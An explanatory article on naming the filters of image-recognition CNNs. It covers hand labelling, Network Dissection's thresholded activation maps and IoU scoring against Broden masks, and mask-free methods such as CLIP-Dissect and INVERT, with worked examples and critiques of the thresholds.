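# Linking concepts to CNN filters with thresholded activation maps and linear probes

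## Filters, activation maps and the first attempts to name them

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes a picture by passing it through layers of small pattern-matchers called filters. Training adjusts the numbers in each filter until the whole network does its task well, such as telling a thousand kinds of object apart. No one decides in advance what a filter should respond to, yet some filters in trained networks respond most strongly to things with ordinary names, such as doors, dogs or wheels. Attaching such names to filters, and judging how useful those names are, is one of the older projects of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts.

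Much of that field has since moved on from single filters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places the naming of single filters near the start of a history that continues with features spread over many filters and circuits of components that work together. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) classes the automatic naming method introduced in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) as a way to generate hypotheses about a network, which researchers then have to check by intervening on the network.

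### What a filter computes

A filter is a small block of weights. In the first layer of AlexNet, a 2012 network, each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colour channels, so it has 363 weights. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. This gives one number, which is large when the patch matches the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the filter along a few pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The resulting grid of numbers is the filter's activation map.

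Filters in later layers do the same thing to the maps of the layer below instead of to pixels. For filter $k$, the value at row $r$ and column $c$ of its map is

$$A_k(r,c) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{j}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,j}(u,v)\,A_j(sr+u,\; sc+v)\Big)$$

where $j$ runs over the maps that the filter reads, $u$ and $v$ over the positions in its block, $b_k$ is the constant, and $s$ is the stride, the number of cells the block moves at each step. A first-layer filter can match little more than an edge or a patch of colour. A fifth-layer filter matches arrangements of whatever the fourth layer picked out, and this is what makes something like a wheel filter possible at all. Papers also call a filter a unit, a channel or a neuron.

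Deeper maps are coarser than the image because a stride above one skips positions and pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small window. From an image a little over 220 pixels wide, AlexNet's first layer produces maps of 55 by 55 cells, its third to fifth layers produce maps of 13 by 13, and the last pooling step leaves 6 by 6. Neighbouring cells in a 13-by-13 map correspond to points 16 pixels apart in the image, so the map can show roughly where a wheel is but not its outline.

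The receptive field of a cell is the region of the image that can affect its value. Its size follows from the architecture alone. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, an article in the journal *Distill*, works it out backwards, one layer at a time. If a cell depends on a square $r_l$ cells wide in the output of layer $l$, and that layer has blocks of width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, then in the layer's input the square is

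$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

cells wide. Starting from one cell of AlexNet's last pooled map, the widths run 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 19, 23, 47 and finally 195 pixels. On paper, then, a single cell draws on most of the picture.

In practice, a cell's value depends on much less of the image than its theoretical receptive field. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured this by making about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a small random patch covering a different spot, and recording how far each copy shifted the filter's response. For the cells with a theoretical width of 195 pixels, the measured width averaged about 72. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) explains the gap mathematically. Influence within the receptive field tends towards a bell curve, so pixels near the centre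 count for far more than those at the edge. Even an area 72 pixels wide can contain several things, so a person who sees a high value in one cell still has to guess which of them caused it.

### The networks and their training images

Four network designs from 2012 to 2015 recur in this literature. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, followed by three layers that have no activation maps. VGG-16 has 16 layers and uses only 3-by-3 filters. GoogLeNet runs filters of several sizes side by side. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, which made it practical to train networks 152 layers deep. The label conv5 refers to AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, and pool5 refers to the pooled version of that layer's output.

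Most of the training uses two collections of photographs, ImageNet and Places. The version of ImageNet that these networks use centres on objects and has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Places centres on scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Its two versions are Places205, with 2.4 million images in 205 categories, and Places365, with 1.6 million in 365. The same architecture learns different filters depending on which collection it is trained on.

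### Naming filters by hand

Early visualisation papers had already suggested that filters detect parts of objects, mostly based on a few images. Zhou and colleagues named filters more systematically, using two AlexNet networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places. For each filter, they collected the 60 images that activated it most, showing only the active region of each. Paid crowd workers described in their own words what the images had in common, marked any that did not fit, and assigned the description to one of six levels, from simple colours to whole scenes. The researchers also planted three images that did not belong, to catch workers who were not paying attention.

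In each layer, about 60% of the filters received a name that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Colours and simple elements were more common in the low layers, and objects and scenes in the high ones. In pool5 of the Places network, 15 of the 256 filters detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. These object detectors were surprising because the training labels named only scenes. Another 115 filters in that layer did not detect objects.

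Zhou and colleagues used 8,220 fully annotated scenes to compare two explanations for why a network forms filters for particular objects, such as lamps. The number of filters for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears, and at 0.84 with how often it is the most informative object for telling scenes apart. They also removed objects from correctly classified pictures, least important first, until the network misclassified the scene. In 87% of the bedrooms, the bed was still there at the end. The network therefore seems to form filters for objects that are useful for its task, but they did not switch off a lamp filter in any of these tests.

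The three-quarters figure is a share of only the filter's 60 best images. It does not account for lamps that failed to activate the filter or for weaker responses further down the ranking. Zhou and colleagues call this share precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat the label as a prediction of when the filter will be active, which makes the same number the label's recall. They also show that this measure does not penalize labels that are too broad. For example, a filter that fires only on cats and dogs gets a perfect score for both "pet" and "animal".

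Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) set a harder test in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* They ran an AlexNet retrained to find objects on photographs in which annotators had outlined 105 kinds of part, such as cow heads and bicycle wheels. Every local peak in a filter's map counted as a detection, however weak. Because receptive fields are square and mostly too big, they learned a correction to move and resize each one to fit the part. A detection was correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.4 of the area the two covered together. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only for a detector that finds most instances with few false alarms.

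The best single conv5 filter for bicycle wheels scored 57, while the best for bicycle saddles scored 2. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then used a search algorithm to pick the best combination of filters for each part, and 34 of the 105 parts passed their threshold of 30. That count is modest given that the test favoured the network by using training images and looking only inside boxes drawn around the right object. When they ignored false positives and counted every part for which a combination found more than half of the instances, the total rose to 71. This means many of the combinations found the part but also fired on many other things.

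The same researchers also named filters by eye. For each filter and each of 16 object classes, an annotator looked at the ten images with the strongest responses and gave the filter a name if at least seven showed the same thing. They found filters for 59 of the 105 parts this way, compared with 34 in the detection test. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to the easier test, since the top ten images include no weak responses or missed parts, and nobody checks the outline closely. Even so, only 7% of filters, on average, got a part name for a given class. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in those of cows and paws in those of cats. Researchers now call such a filter polysemantic.

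Bau and colleagues reproduce filter 246 from this 2016 work in their opening figure and describe it in the caption as detecting bicycle wheels. Their method replaces the human judges with labelled pixels. Net2Vec, a 2018 method, uses a weighted combination of many filters instead of a single one.

### What "filter 246 is a wheel filter" can mean

The sentence can mean that the filter's strongest responses fall on wheels (overlap), that the filter responds to most wheels and little else (detection), or that the network relies on the filter to recognise things that have wheels (use). Each claim needs different evidence, and a page of striking images supports only overlap.

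A filter's activation map can overlap with a concept even when the filter detects that concept poorly and the network doesn't use it. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 photographs through a network, and 100 of them contain a wheel. Of the 20 photographs that activate the filter most, 19 show a wheel exactly where the map is highest, so the overlap claim holds and these photographs would make a persuasive figure. But the filter is active, at some lower level, on 200 photographs, and only 60 of those contain a wheel. The other 140 show dinner plates, clock faces and round windows. The filter is also inactive on 40 of the 100 wheel photographs, mostly where the wheel sits at an angle, so it is a poor wheel detector. The researcher then ablates the filter by setting its output to zero everywhere. The network recognises the vehicle in the same 80 of the 100 wheel photographs before and after ablation,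 because the later layers give this filter's output weights close to zero. The claim that the network uses the filter therefore fails too.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran an early version of the ablation test on real filters. They set one conv5 map at a time to zero and recorded how far the network's score for the correct class fell. For a given class, only about nine of the 256 filters made a clear difference. In this network, 40% of those filters had a part name, compared with 7% of all filters, which is far more than chance would produce. Still, 18% of the filters that mattered responded to nothing the annotators could name.

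Their results also show that ablating filters one at a time can mislead. When they removed all the filters that had seemed unimportant, around 247, at once, the average class score fell by 28.8 points from 69.2, so the network did depend on those filters as a group. A real wheel filter with several near-duplicates could likewise seem unused in the single-filter test. That is why the invented one needed weights close to zero before anyone could say that the network ignored it.

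A large drop is also ambiguous. Hu and colleagues write that selectivity and causal contribution "answer different questions", and they distinguish showing that a component matters from explaining what it does. If ablating filter 246 lowered the network's score for bicycles, the filter might be responding to wheels or to the road under most of them.

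## Datasets with labelled pixels as the source of concepts

To tell whether a filter responds to wheels or to the road under them, a researcher has to know where in the picture the wheels are. Most photographs of a car also show a wheel, so a filter for car bodies and a filter for wheels would be active on much the same photographs, and a researcher could hardly distinguish them using only labels for whole photographs.

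Suppose instead that an annotator has outlined both the car and its wheels in a photograph. The car covers 20,000 pixels, 2,000 of which are wheels. One filter is active on 1,900 pixels, all within the car and 1,600 of them on wheels. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. This filter scores 1,600/2,300, or 0.70, for "wheel" and only 1,900/20,000, or about 0.10, for "car". A second filter is active on 15,000 pixels, all within the car and 1,500 of them on wheels, so it scores 0.75 for "car" and about 0.10 for "wheel". Real filters score much lower than this, but the comparison works the same way.

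### Broden

Network Dissection takes its outlines from Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"), which Bau and colleagues put together from five existing datasets. They also used a program to label every pixel with one of eleven common colour names.

| Category | Average images per class | Classes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 491 | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |
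| Part | 854 | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | Computed |

Each colour appears in 59,250 images on average, so the collection contains at least that many images. The class counts add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the work, gives a total of 1,197. The totals probably differ because some words are counted in more than one category.

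The five sources named things differently, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms until every class matched one English word. They excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and dropped any label with fewer than 10 images. They also ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", so a filter that responded only to left legs could get no better name than "leg".

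One pixel can have several labels. If Pascal-Part labels a black pixel as part of a cat's left front leg, Broden lists it under "cat", "leg" and "black", and all three are candidate concepts for a filter that is active there.

Unlike other concepts, scenes and textures are labelled only at the level of whole images, so the mask for "kitchen" is the entire photograph. Overlap with this mask shows that a filter is active in kitchens, but not what in the kitchen activates it. The sources also differ in which concepts they label. Only OpenSurfaces has labels for materials, for example, so a Pascal photograph of a wooden table has no mask for "wood". To avoid counting such gaps as errors, Bau and colleagues score a concept only on images that have at least one label from its category.

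### Missing, rare and small concepts

A filter can only get a name that is in the dataset. If it responds to something else, the method returns whichever available concept overlaps best. Human raters described one fourth-layer filter of an AlexNet trained on Places as responding to "horizontal lines", while Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". Raters described another filter in that layer as responding to windows, but Network Dissection gave it the texture label "chequered". ADE does have a label for window panes, but the texture scored higher, so a missing label doesn't fully explain the second case.

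Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, showed that a missing concept can hide what a filter responds to. Their method, INVERT, uses labels for whole images, but it also depends on a fixed list of concepts. They applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet's validation photographs, and it labelled filter 154 in the last layer "African chameleon". Earlier work had found that ImageNet networks pick up on Chinese watermarks, so they stamped random text on 100 ImageNet photographs, half of it Chinese and half in Latin letters, and added these as two new concepts. The filter's label changed to "Chinese text", and the filter activated more strongly on a picture with Chinese text than on one without it 99% of the time. The network was the same in both runs, but INVERT could link the filter to Chinese text only after someone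 had suspected watermarks and added the concept.

Rare concepts are also a problem, because Broden requires only ten images per label, and scene labels average 38 images. If a concept has ten images, one odd photograph or careless outline makes up a tenth of the evidence.

The coarseness of the activation map can keep IoU low for small concepts. A door handle 8 pixels square covers 64 pixels, while an active region the size of one cell in AlexNet's later maps covers 256. Even if a filter had such a region centred on every handle and were active nowhere else, its IoU would be 0.25. Bykov and colleagues warn that the small positive scores typical of Network Dissection could sometimes be due to chance.

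In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how hard Broden's concepts are to learn. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the features of an ImageNet network and computed its average precision, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes of Places365. Toilets, for instance, were slightly harder to learn than bathrooms, and showers were much harder. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that researchers should not explain a class by concepts that are harder to learn than the class itself. But part of the gap may be due to the amount of data, because some concepts had barely more than ten positive examples, while the scene network had trained on thousands of photographs per class.

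### The same filters on different photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how much a filter's label depends on the photographs. They ran Network Dissection twice on the same ResNet-18, trained on Places365, once with the ADE20K part of Broden (19,733 images) and once with the Pascal part (10,103 images). In the last layer, 123 filters passed the usual IoU cutoff of 0.04 on both. About half of these had very different labels on the two sets (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to the full list in its appendix).

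| Filter | ADE20K label | Pascal label | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 318 | computer | TV | 0.079 | 0.251 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |

The first two rows are cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues accept as similar concepts, and the other four are clear mismatches.

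Some mismatches occur even when both datasets label the concept. Filter 257 scored 0.279 for buses in Pascal. ADE20K also has a label for buses, and other filters in the same layer received it, but filter 257's top label there was "tent", with a score of 0.042, so its score for buses could not have been higher than that. Of the 69 filters with very different labels, only seven scored above 0.04 for both concepts, so most of them do not seem to be polysemantic.

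Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that results differ between Pascal and ADE20K because of the make-up of their photographs. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. Bedrooms in Pascal tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20K show the room. The activation threshold adds to the effect because it is usually the value that a filter exceeds at 0.5% of all locations in the probing dataset, the set of labelled images used for the test. If a filter responds strongly to horses and weakly to green cloth, horses will fill that top 0.5% in a dataset where they are common. The threshold will be lower in a dataset with almost no horses, so the green cloth of pool tables will exceed it too.

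The choice of photographs also affects concept vectors, which are the weights (one per filter) that a linear classifier learns for a concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained vectors for 32 concepts on each of two sets of photographs, then compared each concept's two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was below 0.1, even though both versions predicted their concepts well.

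They advise using a probing dataset that resembles the training data, and they offer a way to check this. They retrained only the last layer of the scene network on the probing images, with the network's original predictions as the targets. The retrained network reproduced 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. ADE20K is therefore the better match for this network, though an imperfect one.

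Following the advice is difficult because so few datasets have labelled pixels. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) tested the effect of ignoring it. They took a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart and labelled its filters using ADE20K's photographs and human-annotated masks. The best matches for the strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, both far above the cutoff of 0.04. A high score therefore shows only that the filter and the concept overlap in the photographs used for labelling, which here were very different from the network's training images.

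### Masks from segmentation models

A researcher can avoid this mismatch by having another network draw the masks. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a segmentation model trained on ADE20K to assign a concept to each pixel. This let them use held-out photographs from Places365, which have no human-drawn masks, to study a VGG-16 trained on that dataset. They could also study a network that generates images, because the segmentation model can label its output too.

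The vocabulary grew to 1,825 concepts, mostly because the researchers added the top, bottom, left and right half of each kind of object as extra parts. The model could recognise 335 kinds of object, so these halves account for about 1,340 of the 1,452 parts on their list. With an activation threshold of 1% instead of 0.5%, the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

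The segmentation model's masks are often wrong. Their mean IoU with human outlines was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A filter whose active region matched the human outline of every object perfectly would therefore score only about 0.23 on average against these masks. The segmentation model and the CNN being studied may also make the same mistakes, which would make a label look better than it is.

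Bau and colleagues labelled filter 150 "airplane" on an IoU of 0.09, then checked the label separately by using the filter's peak activation to distinguish ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other classes. A simple threshold reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the low IoU did not mean the label was bad. This check uses only image labels, so it gives little information about how well the active region fits the aeroplane.

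The 2020 method still has a closed vocabulary, since the segmentation model can label only the concepts in its training data. La Rosa and Gilpin replace that model with an open-vocabulary one called CAT-Seg, which builds on a network trained on images paired with text. The user types a list of concepts, and the model assigns each pixel the most likely one. With separate lists for objects, parts or colours, a pixel can have one label from each. The framework then searches for the concept, or the logical combination of concepts, that overlaps best with a filter's activations.

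La Rosa and Gilpin compared the three kinds of mask on ADE20K images by labelling the 512 last-layer filters of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They split each filter's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong. For the strongest range, the average IoU was 0.070 with human masks, 0.065 with masks from a closed-vocabulary model and 0.079 with masks from CAT-Seg.

These averages are close together, so their ranking deserves little weight. Scores varied between filters with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and four other open-vocabulary models gave averages from 0.064 to 0.082. Each average also measures overlap with that method's own masks, so a higher average may mean better labels, or it may mean that the model draws regions shaped more like an enlarged activation map. The result does support the claim that model-made masks give about as much overlap as human-made ones on these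 images.

The labels agreed less well. In the strongest range, human masks and CAT-Seg masks led to the same concepts only 56% of the time. Some differences were harmless, such as "CD player" versus "video player", but others were errors, as when CAT-Seg marked upright tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that 19% of the concepts differed and rarely or never appeared in the same pictures, so these differences are unlikely to be only a matter of wording.

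The open list is most useful where no human masks exist. For the bird network, La Rosa and Gilpin used bird photographs and a list that included species, colours and body parts. In their study with 100 participants, people rated the resulting labels 4.30 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 2.59 for the closed-vocabulary labels and 1.51 for those based on ADE20K. They had refined the list for this task, so the comparison favours their method. The closed-vocabulary labels scored higher for how well they fitted the active regions (3.83, against 3.32 for the open-list labels), probably because a label as broad as "bird" is rarely wrong.

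A user can also add concepts later. One filter in the scene network was labelled "trade name" but seemed to respond to shop windows, a concept that ADE20K lacks. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the framework used them and the score rose from 0.093. Some rise is to be expected when the search has more concepts to choose from. The new label still had to overlap better than the old one, which is a fair test of a user's guess, but the user has to guess the right concept first.

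### Methods that need no masks

Other methods give up pixel labels altogether. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, introduced, relies on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each word on a list fits each probing image.
2. The method averages the filter's activation map over all positions, which leaves one number per image.
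3. It picks the word whose scores best match the filter's numbers, giving more weight to images that activate the filter strongly and less to words that fit everything.

The images need no labels, and the list of concepts can contain any words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words, and could label five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes.

CLIP-Dissect was tested on the final layer, where each output has a known correct name. Using Broden's images and words, it found the exact name for 58% of the tested outputs of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, against 44% for Network Dissection. Its results still depended on the choice of photographs. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the similarity in meaning between the chosen word and the true class name was 0.53 with ImageNet photographs and 0.39 with Broden's, using the same 20,000 words.

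INVERT also reduces each map to one number, usually its average, but relies on human labels for whole images. It pairs every image that contains the concept with every image that doesn't, and its score is the fraction of pairs in which the filter is more active on the image with the concept. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The filter is labelled with the concept, or logical combination of concepts, that scores highest. Bykov and colleagues add a significance test to guard against chance matches, but they choose the winner from 1,473 basic concepts before testing it. At the usual 5% level, we would expect about 74 of those concepts to pass even if the filter were unrelated to all of them.

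INVERT was far more accurate than Network Dissection at naming the outputs of ImageNet classifiers. For a ResNet-18, it named 73% correctly, against 19% for Network Dissection. The test suited Network Dissection very poorly, because those outputs have no activation map and the masks came from rough bounding boxes. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs do have activation maps, the methods tied at 95% for one network, and INVERT led by less than four percentage points for the other.

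MILAN keeps some information about location. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) asked people to describe what each filter's active regions had in common. They collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 filters and similar units, then trained a captioning model on them. For a new filter, the model receives the 15 images with the strongest responses, with the active regions marked, and proposes candidate phrases. MILAN picks the phrase that the model rates as most likely for those regions, after a small deduction for phrases that people use for many filters. The result can be as specific as "splashes of water". The score is based on what the model has learned from human descriptions, not on overlap with labelled pixels. Hernandez and colleagues report that the model sometimes describes the surroundings instead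 of the marked regions. The model also receives none of the filter's weaker responses.

Averaging the map, as CLIP-Dissect and INVERT do, again makes it hard to tell a car filter from a wheel filter. The two would get different labels only if the probing images included enough loose wheels, or enough cars with their wheels hidden. To find where filter 154 responded, Bykov and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a photograph of a cardboard box with a watermark. Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the regions behind a response. The heat map for filter 154 covered only the watermark, while the one for a filter labelled "box" covered the box.

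## Scoring a filter by thresholding its activation map

Network Dissection records where a filter responds, which methods that average the activation map do not. Bau and colleagues treat each filter as if it were built to outline a single concept, and they score its outlines against the masks in Broden. This only requires running the images through the network, without training or gradients.

### From activation map to label

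The researcher starts by collecting the values of filter $k$ at every location of its activation map, over all the images. In AlexNet's conv5, that is 169 values per image. The activation threshold $T_k$ is the value that the filter exceeds at 0.5% of these locations:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each filter has its own threshold because filters' activations differ in scale, so a value of 5 may be routine for one filter and extreme for another. The rule also marks the same share of locations as active for every filter, whether or not the filter responds to anything people have a name for.

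The researcher then enlarges the map to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values that change steadily between neighbouring cells. Suppose two cells have values of 8 and 4, their centres are 16 pixels apart, and the threshold is 7. The value drops by 1 every 4 pixels, so the active region ends 4 pixels from the centre of the first cell. The outline is smooth, but the values between cell centres are estimates. Zhou and colleagues note in the journal version that the outline can also be off by a few pixels, because the method places each value at the centre of the receptive field and the filter may respond to something off-centre.

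Every pixel of the enlarged map at or above $T_k$ counts as active. If $M_k(x)$ is the set of active pixels in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over all images with at least one label from the concept's category.

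The score sums pixels across all images before dividing, so large objects dominate it. A door that fills 40,000 pixels counts as much as 400 distant doors of 100 pixels each. Active pixels in images without a door also lower the score, because they enlarge the union.

The filter's label is the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the filter a detector of that concept alone, even if other concepts also pass the cutoff. They score a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of distinct concepts its filters detect, so ten filters that detect dogs add one to the total.

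### A filter that barely passes

Suppose the images with object labels contain 10 million pixels. A filter is active on 50,000 of them, doors cover 100,000, and the two regions share 6,000. The union is 50,000 + 100,000 − 6,000 = 144,000 pixels, so the IoU is 6,000/144,000, or 0.042. If no other concept scores higher, this filter counts as a door detector. Yet only 12% of its active pixels lie on doors, and it is inactive on 94% of door pixels.

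The score is still well above chance. Doors cover 1% of the pixels, so 50,000 active pixels scattered at random would hit doors about 500 times, for an IoU of 500/149,500, or about 0.003. The filter's active pixels fall on doors 12 times as often, so something about doors, or about what usually surrounds them, must raise its response. But a filter for tall rectangles of any kind would get the same score if 12% of its active pixels fell on doors, and "door" would be a poor description of it.

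### The highest score a concept can reach

The size of a concept limits its IoU, however well the filter responds to it. Let $q$ be the share of pixels on which the filter is active and $p$ the share that the concept covers. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two regions, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

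For the doors above, the ceiling is 0.5%/1%, or 0.5. With $q$ at 0.5%, the ceiling falls to 0.04 when a concept covers 12.5% of the pixels, so a concept that covers more can't pass. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels can't pass either, because even if the filter is active on all of it, the rest of the active region is too big.

Between these limits, the cutoff is much stricter for some concepts than for others. The following figures use the same formula, with $q$ at 0.5%.

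| Share of pixels the concept covers (also the chance overlap) | Highest possible IoU | Share of active pixels that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 11.5% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

The clearest case is Broden's eleven colours, which each cover about 9% of the pixels on average. A filter needs 74% of its active pixels on a colour of that size to count as a detector. A filter with 70% of its active pixels on blue would fail, while the door filter passes with 12% on doors.

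These limits are approximate for any given category because $q$ is 0.5% over the whole dataset, while the IoU uses only the images labelled for that category. If a filter is active on 5% of the pixels in the texture photographs, it could score up to 0.33 for a texture that fills 15% of those pixels. If another filter is active on only 0.05% of the pixels in photographs with material labels, it could not pass for any material that covers more than 1.25% of those pixels. Interpolation can also shift the active share slightly.

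The 2020 version mostly avoids this problem because its segmentation model labels every image. Bau and colleagues kept the cutoff at 0.04, so if a filter is active on 1% of the pixels, a concept can pass only if it covers between 0.04% and 25% of them.

### Why 0.5%, and why 0.04

Zhou and colleagues chose a small active share to find what each filter is most selective for. They tried shares from 0.25% to 4% on the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. Below 0.5%, the method identified fewer objects, since some objects no longer reached the threshold. Above 0.5%, more filters got general labels such as colours and textures. Two filters that scored highest for paintings and horses at 0.5% both scored highest for "brown" at larger shares.

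Zhou and colleagues conclude that both filters are broadly sensitive to brown and that only their strongest responses are specific. That may be right, but the ceiling on scores would also favour brown at looser thresholds. A colour that covers 10% of the pixels can't score above 0.05 when the filter is active on 0.5% of them, but it can reach 0.4 when the filter is active on 4%. A large concept can therefore more easily become the label at a looser threshold, even if the filter isn't especially sensitive to it. Either way, a label at the usual setting describes the top 0.5% of a filter's responses, and the weaker ones may match something else.

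Bau and colleagues do not derive the 0.04 cutoff. They defend it by arguing that a different cutoff changes how many filters count as detectors but not how the networks rank. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the cutoff surprisingly low and objects that even the best filters shown reach an IoU of only about 0.3.

The complaint about the best filters is too harsh. The highest score on Bau and colleagues' project page is 0.293, for a ResNet filter matched to trains. If the active region and the trains covered equal areas, 45% of each would overlap the other. That is respectable for a map with so few cells and a filter that wasn't trained to outline trains.

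Freiesleben's objection still has merit near the cutoff, even though the rankings are stable. A ranking adds up hundreds of filters, so it can stay the same despite many wrong labels if they are about equally common in every network, but this doesn't make any single label reliable. The door filter's overlap is 6,000 pixels, and the minimum to pass is 5,770. If the overlap shrank by 231 pixels, less than one cell of AlexNet's conv5 map, while both regions kept their size, the filter would no longer count as a door detector.

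Real filters near the cutoff also give reason for doubt. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale and colleagues (2020) looked at filters that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in a VGG-16 trained on Places365. The four example pictures on the project's website included a bus for one filter with an IoU of 0.15, but not for two filters with an IoU of 0.04.

Even a filter with a higher score can respond to more than the concept it is matched to. One GoogLeNet filter counts as an airplane detector with an IoU of 0.144, but Bau and colleagues describe it as responding to both jets and white ellipsoids. The "airplane" score doesn't show the response to ellipsoids, because Broden has no such concept and the extra active pixels only lower the IoU.

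Labels can even change between samples of the same probing dataset. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports how often each filter's most common label came up when Network Dissection was rerun on resampled sets of Broden images. Stability varied a lot between networks. It was highest for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches instead of with stacked convolutions, and lowest for ConvNeXt-Base, a modern CNN. One rerun on resampled images is therefore a quick check on any label that matters.

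### Layers

Early layers mostly match colours and textures, and later ones mostly match objects and parts. The journal version gives counts by category for the filters that human raters could name in an AlexNet trained on Places205.

| Layer | Filters with a name | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
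| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours and textures make up 96% of the named filters in conv1 and 18% in conv5. The change is gradual, and objects are already the largest group in conv3. Two filters in conv1 have object names, but each probably matches a colour or edge that is common in that object, since a block of 11 by 11 pixels can't contain much of an object.

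Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. In the 2020 study's VGG-16, the number of distinct parts detected peaked two layers before the last convolutional layer. The peak layer had 25 parts and 28 objects, while the last had 22 parts and 51 objects. This fits the idea that later layers assemble objects from parts, though counts alone can't show that they do.

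### Architecture and width

Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first by number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. (DenseNet is a 2016 design in which each layer takes the maps of many earlier layers as input.) They suggest that deeper networks allow more interpretable filters. Most of their counts appear only in plots, but the workshop paper *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 2017) gives exact numbers of object detectors for two of the networks.

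| Network | Training images | Filters in the layer | Object detectors | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

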